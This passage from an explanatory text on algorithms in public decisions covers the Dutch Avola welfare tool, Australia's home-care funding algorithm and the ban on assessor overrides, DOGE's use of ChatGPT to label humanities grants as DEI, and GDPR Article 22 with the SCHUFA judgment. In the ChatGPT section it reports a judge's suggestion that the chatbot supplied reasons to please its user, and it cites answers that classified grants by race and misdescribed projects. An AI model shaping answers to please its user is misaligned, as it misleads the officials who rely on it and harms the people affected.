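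It is less clear how much a reader can learn from a real entry. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed Dutch city's entry for Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its developers have written from the law and legal experts have checked, and it does not learn from past cases. The entry lists the data and legal provisions Avola uses and explains how to complain. It also stresses that Avola makes no decisions automatically, because a caseworker always makes the final decision.

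The researchers worked with four municipal employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. They gave participants a map of the system, based mainly on the register, and asked what was missing. They then applied a method from safety engineering that traces how an accident could happen even when every safeguard exists on paper.

In one scenario from de Troya and colleagues, the government's data about a citizen are out of date, so a program called Avola wrongly finds her ineligible. The caseworker believes that Avola simply applies the law, so she does not look for a mistake, and the citizen loses money she is entitled to. One participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers make decisions. Caseworkers might be short of time, or reluctant to disagree with Avola if they then had to justify themselves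 to the staff who check such cases. De Troya and colleagues describe the statement that caseworkers make the decisions as a "comforting but shaky reassurance".

The study did not show that the reassurance was false. Its scenario was hypothetical and none of its eight participants was a caseworker, so we cannot learn from it how often caseworkers disagree with Avola or whether they have time to. A program that applies written rules should also be easier to question than the tax authority's model. If the screen shows that Avola has rejected an application because of the citizen's savings, the caseworker can ask for a recent bank statement. The register entry did not explain the program in enough detail for an outsider to know whether caseworkers can do this.

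The entry also listed the city's assessments of Avola's effects on data protection and fundamental rights, but not their findings. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment and saw no evidence of violations. The assessment was much weaker on accuracy. The answer to a question about how the city measured Avola's errors was that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The city did not track error rates. An employee attributed gaps in the assessment to a lack of expertise or resources.

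Registers can be useful even when few citizens read them. Having to fill one in makes an agency list its algorithms and consider their risks. A citizen with a rejected application may get little from an entry, but an ombudsman or journalist could use it to ask better questions. Rotterdam's court of auditors found in 2024 that it was unclear whom that city's register was supposed to inform. For Avola, the most useful addition would be figures on how often caseworkers reach a different result from the program and how often a complaint later proves either of them wrong, though the city would first have to start counting these errors.

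## Australian home-care assessors who may not change the result

The register entry for Avola stressed that a caseworker always makes the final decision. In Australia, a person also signs every decision on how much home care an older applicant can get, but since 1 November 2025 that person has had to sign for the funding level an algorithm calculates. The assessor who interviewed the applicant is not allowed to change the level either, even if they think it is clinically wrong. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the health department had administered this system unreasonably.

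### From the interview to a funding level

A royal commission on aged care recommended in 2021 that Australia replace its separate assessment schemes with one. In response, the health department developed the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital form that an assessor completes while interviewing an older person. The assessors work for organisations under contract to the department. These contracts are worth $1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's report *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

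The form contains 11 clinically validated instruments, each a standard test or questionnaire for a single ability or condition, such as mobility, incontinence, depression or memory. The assessor uses only those that the person's situation calls for.

Two algorithms then process the answers, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains. The first decides whether the person qualifies for continuing help at home and how much money she gets. It can place her in a basic support scheme or in one of the eight levels of the main scheme, Support at Home. When that scheme began, level 1 was worth about $10,700 a year and level 8 about $78,100. The second algorithm sets her priority, which affects how long she waits for the money.

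The department describes the funding algorithm as having three layers. The first covers what the person can do for herself, and the second covers how well her needs are already being met. Two widows who both struggle to shower and cook can differ on the second layer if one has a daughter who comes every morning. The third covers "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help. This layer uses regression equations, which give each fact a numerical weight, as the Austrian employment model did.

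SocialMag reports that after the calculation, the assessor still helps to prepare the person's support plan, and that professionals can approve some services, but only within the limits set by the result.

### How the power to override narrowed

Under the Aged Care Act 2024, an assessment delegate is responsible for the funding decision. She approves access to care and then decides the level. The emails and guidance in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), released under freedom of information law, show how little choice she had when the act took effect.

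On 31 October 2025, the department issued a new edition of its assessment manual. Assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend a residential home or short-term help, such as restorative care or end-of-life care. For ongoing help at home, they had to accept the result. If the algorithm gave someone level 3, the assessor could not raise it to level 4, which was worth about $7,700 more a year. The department made no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, although it advised assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

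The department called this a clarification based on legal advice. The act requires delegates to follow the criteria in the rules, and the department read section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 as not allowing a different level. But one of the questions it prepared for its staff began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that assessors would use their judgement when they completed the form.

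The software kept its override function, and assessors who used it had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessor's organisation as part of managing its contract. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach" while people adjusted, but an organisation that depends on a government contract has good reason to discourage its staff from overriding results.

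The rules also had a gap. An official wrote in an email of 19 October 2025 that they set out the first two layers of the algorithm but not the regression equations in the third. A delegate could therefore know all the answers, think the level looked too low, and still be unable to work out from the rules which answer was responsible. She could tell the older person what the level was, what the assessor had recorded and how to ask for a review.

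The delegate can still request a correction within 42 days if she finds that the assessor recorded an answer wrongly. Because the law treats the level as her decision, the older person also has 28 days to request a review. But if the answers are right, she has to approve the level even if she disagrees with it. Studying the file for an hour leads to the same result as signing it unread. This is different from rubber-stamping, where officials could reach another result if they considered the case. More time or better training would not help this delegate, because she no longer has a decision to make about the level.

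### What the reviewers of the trial endorsed

When staff asked how they could know that the algorithm would give the right result, the department's prepared answer was that it had built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments. These came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data, and the released papers include Taylor Fry's report.

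Taylor Fry's opinion was narrower than the department's answer might suggest. The consultants considered whether the 22,002 assessments were good enough for building a classification system, but they did not review the model the department would build. They mainly had in mind a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining anyone's funding, and they thought it prudent to run any such system this way for a period first. They also described an important limit on their opinion, which was that a person might keep the final say. Their scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. They urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

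They also described gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants, at most about 660 people, had completed each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale, probably because the others did not meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors had hardly used the memory and cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. The model may therefore have had less data about dementia to learn from than one would expect from a trial with 22,002 participants.

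The department had more data by the time it finished the algorithm, and told the Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed later changes. However, Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing revealed that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. These statements can both be true, because the department could have tested the questions on thousands of people without testing the calculation that turns their answers into funding.

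A further problem, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, is that each of the 11 instruments has its own error rate, and the errors compound when the algorithm combines them. If each instrument independently gave a misleading result 5% of the time, someone who took all 11 would have a 43% chance of at least one misleading result, and someone who took three would have a 14% chance. The share of wrong funding levels could be lower, because one error may be too small to change the level, and two may cancel out. Only a comparison with what happened to people afterwards could show how often the level is wrong, and the article notes that no such studies exist.

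### Consistency and clinical judgement

The government defends the algorithm as a fair way to share out limited money. The department believes people with similar characteristics and needs should receive the same funding. If assessors could raise the level, someone with a generous assessor would get more than an identical applicant with a strict one, and other people might have to wait longer. Applicants would rarely find out, because they do not see each other's assessments. Discretion can also do more harm than this, as the Dutch officials who spoke of an "Antillean nest" show.

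The algorithm guarantees that people with the same recorded answers get the same level. But two assessors may record different answers about the same person, and people with the same answers may have different needs. The department's staff expected to be asked whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. Their prepared answer described the three layers and did not mention hardship.

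A reported underspend also complicates the argument from limited money. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that Rebekha Sharkie, a Centre Alliance MP, told parliament the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. At the end of June, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed providers' limited capacity. If he is right, raising someone's level might not get them more help soon, though it would record what they needed.

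Critics of the algorithm argue that a trained assessor who has met the applicant may know something the form does not capture. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports that the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in February 2026 whether the reforms were "robo aged care". She was alluding to Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel, made the same comparison because assessors cannot change a result they disagree with.

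Open Forum's article adds that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, and so underestimate needs related to memory, safety and complex care. The ban on overrides makes this harder to check. In Allegheny County, researchers could learn from the cases in which staff departed from the score, but Australian assessors have to accept the result, so the records don't show whether they agreed with it.

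The department could close this gap without restoring the override by having assessors record their own choice of level before they see the result, as Austrian counsellors could have done. It could then review the cases with the largest differences to find out what the form had left out. If assessors usually chose a higher level, that would not prove the algorithm wrong, since they do not have to pay for the care.

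### Complaints and reviews

Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew another 215 requests for review, and 102 requests had no legal standing.

Of these 541 requests, 224 ended in a ruling, and 132 of those rulings (59%) brought some change. That percentage is not the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review usually have a reason to think something is wrong. It also doesn't show whether the mistakes were in the interviews or in the formula. If the rules bind a reviewer as tightly as they bind a delegate, she can change a level only by finding that an answer was wrong or missing. The 132 changes would then mostly reflect faulty interviews, and reviews would leave any fault in the formula uncorrected.

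The withdrawals are hard to interpret too. Some people may have accepted an explanation or obtained a new assessment. Others may have been too ill to continue, or may have died.

Some complaints were about the wait for funding rather than the amount. SocialMag describes a family who faced a wait of ten to eleven months, although the mother had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs. For someone whose condition is getting worse, the priority algorithm may matter as much as the funding algorithm, because even generous funding does not help her until it arrives.

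The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) warned that the scheme's current settings were "all too often accelerating decline". It listed flaws in the assessment tool among the causes, along with long waits, rising prices, the structure of co-payments and too much reliance on hardship processes. Because these causes act together, it is difficult to say how much of the decline comes from the tool.

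### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes, he found that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, which supports the department's reading of its rules. But he severely criticized how the department had arrived at those rules. Orange City Life reports his conclusion that officials there had failed to grasp important parts of the law they had themselves drawn up, and perhaps still failed to.

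The department's public statements about testing also gave a misleading impression. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian article, reports that the statements seemed to describe trials and consultation on the current model, but these had concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

Anderson found that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. This complicates the case both for relying on the algorithm and for letting assessors override it. The algorithm can produce consistent results only if competent people supply the answers, and an override is a better safeguard when a nurse uses it than when someone without clinical training does. If the department restores the override, it will need to check qualifications first.

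He called the tool a "technological black box", although the official who described the equations in October 2025 had written that it was "not a black box model". Both were right in a sense. The algorithm follows fixed rules and equations, which were opaque to the public because they were secret, not because they were too complex for an expert to examine.

The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. Reproducibility is a good test of the disclosure, and outsiders can reproduce results from the published Austrian equation for the cases it covers. An Australian applicant would need the same level of detail about all three layers, including the regression weights, to learn whether a different answer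 would have raised her level. She would also need the rules of the priority algorithm to understand her place in the queue.

The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong, so it does not confirm Orange City Life's statement that many were inappropriate. The report is strong evidence about the law, the secrecy and the weak supervision, but it does not show whether an average assessor would have set funding more accurately. Anderson asked for an independent clinical evaluation to find out.

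The most important of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The best-interests ground may be too broad. More help is in the best interests of almost anyone who needs care, so a delegate could use this ground to raise nearly every level. A delegate who found a result clinically inappropriate would at least have to say what the algorithm had missed.

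### The department's answer and the override bill

The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expected to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year.

Escalation would let an official with more authority review the hardest cases while keeping most results consistent. Anderson doubted that the referral procedure announced in July 2026 was enough. Under this procedure, the assessor who has met the person still depends on a department that has not met them. The procedure also helps only if someone recognises a case as exceptional, and if an algorithm slightly underestimated many people's needs, its errors would look ordinary.

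Several politicians wanted to go further. The opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to let assessors vary the result if, in their clinical judgement, it was inaccurate. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. An explanation in every notice could give people who never meet a willing assessor something to dispute themselves. According to a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed a bill to restore human control but the government is blocking it in the lower house.

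In November 2026, Head Topics reports, a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment. This was one of 19 recommendations in its interim report on Support at Home. The committee also asked the department to review how much people pay towards services such as cleaning and gardening, since they must cover between 5% and 80% of the cost. A higher funding level may be of little use to people who cannot afford their share. Labor senators, whose party is in government, reserved their comments for the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry by a year.

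### A discretion that the software left out

Changing the law does not guarantee that officials will regain their discretion, as an earlier Australian case shows. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined a largely automated system that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs. People who do so repeatedly enter a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs them a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, they lose the payment altogether and must wait four weeks before applying again.

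Until 2022, an official at the agency Services Australia had to decide whether the person had persistently failed to meet the obligations and whether there was a reasonable excuse. If there was none, the law required the official to impose the penalty. In April 2022, Parliament gave officials discretion. They now also had to consider whether to reduce or cancel the payment in view of the person's circumstances.

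Suppose a man has no good excuse for missing his last appointment, but he is sleeping in his car and starts a job in three weeks. Under the old law, these facts could not prevent his payment from being cancelled once the official had rejected his excuse. The new law required the official to consider them before cancelling the payment.

Nobody built this step into the computer system, so the system kept cancelling payments automatically. By the time the employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024, more than two years after the change, 964 people had lost their payments. Another 45 lost theirs afterwards under a related provision that the department had not yet paused. The Ombudsman found the cancellations under the amended provision unlawful. Losing the payment could be catastrophic, since it was already below the poverty line.

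Officials still investigated people's excuses, so a diagram of the system would have shown a human in the loop. But the law now also required them to decide a second question, which the software settled instead. An official who carefully rejected a weak excuse might not have known that the second decision was also hers to make.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the failure partly to the drafting of the 2022 law, when the department's policy staff did not consult enough with its operational staff or with Services Australia, which had to apply the law. Quality checks at both agencies then missed the problem. The Ombudsman recommended annual training in the use of discretion, among other things. Training would not have been enough, because the system cancelled payments without an official first using her discretion.

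The law did not let home-care assessors use the software's override function to change a funding level, whereas officials in the unemployment system could not make a choice the law gave them because their software did not offer it. If parliament restores the override in home care, the health department will also have to rewrite its manual and stop treating overrides as a matter for contract managers. It could then test the change on an invented applicant. An assessor would raise her from level 3 to level 4, a delegate would sign the decision, and someone would check which level the payment system used.

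## American humanities grants cancelled on a chatbot's reasons

In the first days of April 2025, the holders of more than 1,400 American humanities grants, together worth over $100 million, received cancellation letters. Two officials had chosen the grants from a spreadsheet, relying partly on one-line explanations that one of them had obtained from ChatGPT. An Australian home-care assessor sees a funding level without the weights behind it, whereas each ChatGPT output came with a reason. The man whose name was on the letters did not know that a chatbot had written the reasons, and he later conceded that some of them did not hold up.

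The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), the Authors Guild and others sued the grant-making agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities. On 7 May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cancellations unlawful in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. Her opinion describes the process in unusual detail because the plaintiffs had questioned the officials under oath and obtained their emails and spreadsheets.

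### From staff ratings to a prompt

The endowment normally takes a long time to choose its grants. Panels of experts review the applications, staff make recommendations, a council of private citizens considers them, and the chair decides. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about twenty years, could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, and the examples he recalled involved people who had broken the grant terms.

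In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. DEI is a loose term for efforts to include groups that have suffered exclusion or discrimination. The endowment's staff went through the grants awarded since President Biden took office and made a spreadsheet rating each one's connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

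On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the endowment's leaders. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up within his executive office to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or assessed humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

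Wolfson sent them the staff's spreadsheet the next day. Cavanaugh testified that they read the short description of each project and looked at the size of the grant and how much of it was unspent. They did not read the applications or the experts' reviews.

Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each project's description with the same prompt, which began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" and then giving a brief explanation. Fox said he wanted to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI.

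He copied the answers into spreadsheets and combined them with the staff's ratings. The resulting lists had a column for whether each grant involved DEI and another for the "DEI Rationale". Fox and Cavanaugh presented the lists to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman.

### What each official understood

Fox had not defined DEI in the prompt, and he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The words "relate at all" were also very broad, since almost any project about people has some connection with inclusion. He did nothing to prevent ChatGPT from classifying grants by race. He called its answers an intermediate step, but the government could not give an example of Fox reading a rationale, disagreeing with it and sparing the grant.

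McDonald understood the projects better than Fox did, but nobody told him that Fox had used ChatGPT. He testified that he did not consider AI a suitable tool for choosing grants to cancel. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that cancelling a grant was unjustified if its rationale made clear that the project had no DEI component. In the same email he accepted that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding".

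Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The day before, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not pressured them and that the claim was a tactic to make McDonald move faster.

When the plaintiffs' lawyers showed McDonald some of the rationales, he agreed that they were inadequate. One project was to digitise flap books, which have parts that readers can lift, so that the flaps still worked on a screen. ChatGPT's rationale was that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant. He also could not explain some of the grants that survived, such as one for 200 new entries on the Revolutionary era in an encyclopaedia of Virginia.

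McDonald nevertheless maintained that he made the final decision. The Free Speech Center's encyclopaedia entry *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) likewise describes him as cancelling the grants based on information from his subordinates. McMahon found that the documents contradicted him. In her view, Fox and Cavanaugh made the decisions and McDonald only allowed them to use his name.

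Fox sent the letters from an address outside the endowment, and someone at DOGE probably typed McDonald's signature. One version told grantees that their project no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and failed to comply with the grant's terms, and that the endowment was redirecting its money to support the president's agenda. Nobody had checked whether the grantees had broken any terms. The letter did not mention DEI or include the rationale from the spreadsheet.

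Grantees who asked the endowment for an explanation could learn very little. Its chief information officer told one of them that DOGE had cancelled the award and that "NEH staff, like myself, didn't realize it was happening", but he could not say why DOGE had cancelled it.

The grantees learned of ChatGPT's role only because they went to court. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them revealed the use of AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, it produced about 3,700 more. According to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), the court released the spreadsheets in March 2026, eleven months after the letters.

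### Plastic cities and Chinese American veterans

One of the cancelled projects, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded or pressed city governments to change their building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes, with the tag "#DEI" at the end. Its reason was that the description showed how the industry had influenced officials to favour plastics, which affected waste management and infrastructure codes.

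This is a fair summary of the project, but it doesn't connect plastics with diversity, equity or inclusion. Without the "Yes" and the tag, a reader could not tell which answer it was meant to support. It was also nearly 180 characters long, about 50% over the prompt's limit. An official defending the label would have had to supply the connection herself, perhaps by arguing that the waste had ended up in poor neighbourhoods. She would have needed the application to check whether the project was about that.

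ChatGPT gave opposite answers for two projects about veterans. The WWII Chinese American GI Project planned a series of discussions about Chinese Americans who had served in wars from the Second World War to Afghanistan. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because the project recognised the contributions of Chinese American veterans. Another project invited veterans, serving soldiers and people in West Texas to discuss literature about war. ChatGPT classified this one as not DEI because it "focuses on veterans".

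These rationales do explain the difference. Both projects were about veterans, but ChatGPT flagged the one about veterans of Chinese descent. Unlike the plastics rationale, which gave no intelligible reason, the rationale for flagging this project gave a clear reason, but one the government could not lawfully use. That reason would also have been much more useful to the grantee, who could have challenged it as racial discrimination.

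McMahon thought it would hardly be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to satisfy him. Chatbots do tend to agree with their users, but she offered this as a possibility, not a finding. The West Texas answer shows that ChatGPT did not always produce a reason to cancel. The prompt's low bar and undefined term are enough to explain many of the strange results.

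### What the court held

McMahon held that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress had given the endowment's funding powers to its chair, and the president could not transfer them to someone else by executive order. In 2025, before the plaintiffs obtained the internal documents, she had concluded they were not yet likely to win on this point. The emails and testimony about who had really made the decisions led her to a different conclusion.

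She also held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A government may choose its own message, but the endowment pays scholars and writers to express their own ideas, so the government could not withdraw their grants because it disliked the views it saw in them. A new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants, but it could not cancel existing ones because it associated them with Biden. It did not matter whether a project actually concerned DEI, because officials had cancelled it believing that it did.

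The third violation was of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against discrimination by the government. The officials had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to choose which grants to cancel. Courts allow the government to classify by race only if the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government said it was rewarding merit and reducing waste, but McMahon found that the cancellations would fail even the most lenient test, because concerning Black people does not make a project wasteful. Fox had testified that ChatGPT was right to flag a film about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, because "It's focused on a singular race".

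The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon compared this argument to a television comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She added that lawyers who file invented citations cannot escape punishment by blaming the chatbot that generated them. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". Under the Constitution, AI-generated classifications count as the government's own once it uses them in official actions.

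The cancellations would have been illegal even if Fox had written every rationale himself instead of using AI, because DOGE would still have lacked authority and the grounds would still have been discriminatory. His word searches and Cavanaugh's list of "Biden Grants" were open to the same objections, and neither involved a chatbot.

The ruling also leaves open whether a rationale like the one about plastics could ever be an adequate reason for a decision. The Authors Guild's side had argued that the mass cancellation was arbitrary because nobody had considered the grants individually. McMahon declined to decide that claim, which fell under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal law on how agencies make decisions. Suppose an official with proper authority asks ChatGPT whether applications fit a programme on medieval history and rejects those that get a "No". She would be responsible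 for the results as if they were her own, but the ruling does not settle whether a one-line answer is enough to justify a rejection.

McMahon declared the cancellations void and forbade the government to repeat them on the same grounds. She did not order it to pay the grants immediately, and grantees may need to sue in another court to enforce a right to payment. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had won $60,000 to write a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade. She said the endowment had required her to take a year's leave from her job. Her grant year would have ended on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling.

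After the judgment, ACLS was appealing McMahon's earlier dismissal of claims about the closure of the endowment's offices and programmes. A hearing was set for 29 May 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* lists the Authors Guild's case as ongoing.

### Fluent reasons that may not be grounds

An official who receives a chatbot's sentence beginning "This project" may not notice that nobody has explained how the chatbot produced it, because the sentence reads as if someone had thought about the project. A judge can see that the same explanation is missing when she receives only a number, such as a COMPAS score of eight.

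A language model such as ChatGPT writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given everything before it. Fox's prompt required the "Yes" or "No" to come first, so ChatGPT generated the explanation to follow an answer it had already given. Some models work through a question before they reply, and if Fox used one of these, it may have processed the project's details first. Even then, the explanation in the spreadsheet might not describe how the model reached its answer. An explanation can be accurate about the project without showing the official why the answer was yes.

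The chatbot's answer may not have decided whether a grant was cancelled. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 had been identified as related to DEI and about 420 had not, so a grant without that label still had roughly a nine in ten chance of cancellation. A "Yes" removed the remaining chance of being spared, because Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep.

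McMahon found that the officials had cancelled the 1,057 grants solely because of the label. The figures do not contradict her, since people can act on one reason even if they would otherwise have found another. The figures may also explain why nobody took much trouble over the rationales. The rationales would have mattered under McDonald's request of 1 April, which would have spared grants without a DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected it.

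Anyone can test a stated reason by applying it to cases that were decided the other way. ChatGPT classified the preservation of old Boston Pops concert recordings as DEI because it would share "valuable cultural heritage". The project on George Washington's papers would also do that, but DOGE kept its grant, so the rationale cannot explain why only the Boston Pops project lost its money. This test requires no knowledge of how ChatGPT works, but it does require the rationales and the lists of cancelled and kept grants, and the grantees had only a form letter.

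Written reasons also have an advantage over a score. McDonald had to read only one line to recognise that the flap-book rationale was wrong. If the spreadsheet had given the project a DEI score of seven out of ten, he could have thought it too high but could not have pointed to the mistake. The absurd rationales did most to discredit this process, but a plausible one is more dangerous because it gives a busy official no reason to open the application and see what the description left out. Supposed rationality at least requires her to assume that there is a sound method behind a score, whereas she may accept a fluent explanation without realising that she is assuming anything.

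### eCAT and explanations built from an examiner's findings

American agencies used software to produce official explanations long before ChatGPT. The Social Security Administration, which pays federal disability benefits, requires the state examiners who decide initial applications to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). This tool works more simply than the AI that some agencies now also use to review claims, as in Medicare's WISeR programme.

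The software takes the examiner through the questions that the disability rules require, in a fixed order. They include whether the applicant has a severe impairment, whether it matches one on an official list, what she can still do despite it, and whether she could return to her old job or do another. The examiner enters findings and supporting evidence, which eCAT assembles into a Disability Determination Explanation that becomes part of the case file.

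Suppose a warehouse worker with a back injury applies. The examiner finds that he can stand for six hours a day and lift twenty pounds. That rules out his old job but not lighter work, so the examiner rejects the claim. The explanation records these findings and how they led to the refusal. If his doctor believes he can stand for only two hours, the worker knows which finding to challenge, and correcting it could change the result.

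Both eCAT and Fox's spreadsheet used software to help produce the reasons for an official's decision, but eCAT builds its explanation from the examiner's own findings and follows the order of the legal test. Fox had made no findings about the plastics project before ChatGPT gave him a reason to cancel it, and the question he asked was not based on any statute. The examiner can also explain her decision without the software, because she knows what she found and which rule she applied.

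An explanation from eCAT can still misrepresent how the examiner reached her decision. She may make up her mind when she first reads the file and then enter whatever findings lead to that result, and the document will look as complete as one written after careful thought. The fixed questions may also distract her from something unusual about the applicant that they do not cover. The software can ensure that she answers every required question, but not that her answers are honest or correct. The warehouse worker is still better placed than the historian of plastics, because even if the examiner chose the six hours to fit her conclusion, he can produce his doctor's report and make her, or a judge on appeal, address it.

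## Laws that require a human decision-maker

The rules on American disability claims require examiners to record their own findings, whatever software they use. But most laws on automated decisions require only that a person take part, without specifying how much that person must do.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing them a benefit would. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Public bodies mostly need a law authorising the decision, because someone applying for a benefit has no contract with the agency and can hardly refuse consent if she needs the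 money.

Because of the word "solely", Article 22 read literally does not apply if a clerk presses a button to accept each result, so an agency could avoid the restriction by employing such a clerk. Regulators tried to prevent this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Britain's regulator likewise wrote that rubber-stamping a decision does not exempt it from Article 22. But this was guidance, and an agency could still argue that its officials did more than rubber-stamp the results.

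### When the score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) instead addressed the gap by asking how much a credit score influenced a lender's decision. A lender had refused a loan to a German woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the removal of entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

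Hesse's data protection commissioner refused to intervene, so OQ went to court. The German judges asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, held that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The article applies when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically. The effects were significant because, as the German court had found, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the calculation counts as the decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless one of the exceptions applies.

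The court was worried that people would otherwise have no way to get an explanation. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give OQ an explanation, and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA reached the score, so it could not have explained the score to her. Loomis was in a similar position in Wisconsin, since the company that knew how COMPAS worked had not sentenced him.

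The judgment also strengthened the rules for public bodies. When a decision is based on contract or consent, Article 22 gives the person at least the right to give her own view, contest the result and have a human intervene. The article does not list these safeguards for decisions that a statute authorises, but the CJEU held that such a statute must provide them too.

After SCHUFA, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 just because an official signed the decision. But the outcome depends heavily on the facts, and Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the CJEU had relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The judgment sets no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. If the same test applied to the cases described earlier, the Polish clerks, who hardly ever changed a profile, would probably meet it, Virginia's judges, who often ignored recommendations for diversion, probably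 would not, and the supervisors in Allegheny County would be a hard case.

Even if officials' decisions usually match an algorithm's score, a court would have to find out whether the score determined those decisions or the officials would have made them anyway. An agency could gather evidence on this by hiding the score from officials in a sample of cases, as Austria's employment service could have done.

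SCHUFA also concerned a private company that sold scores to others. The court's argument about a gap in protection is weaker when an agency calculates its own scores, because the agency cannot say that someone else has the explanation. Austria's highest administrative court nevertheless applied the judgment to the employment service's own model.

### What the person must be told

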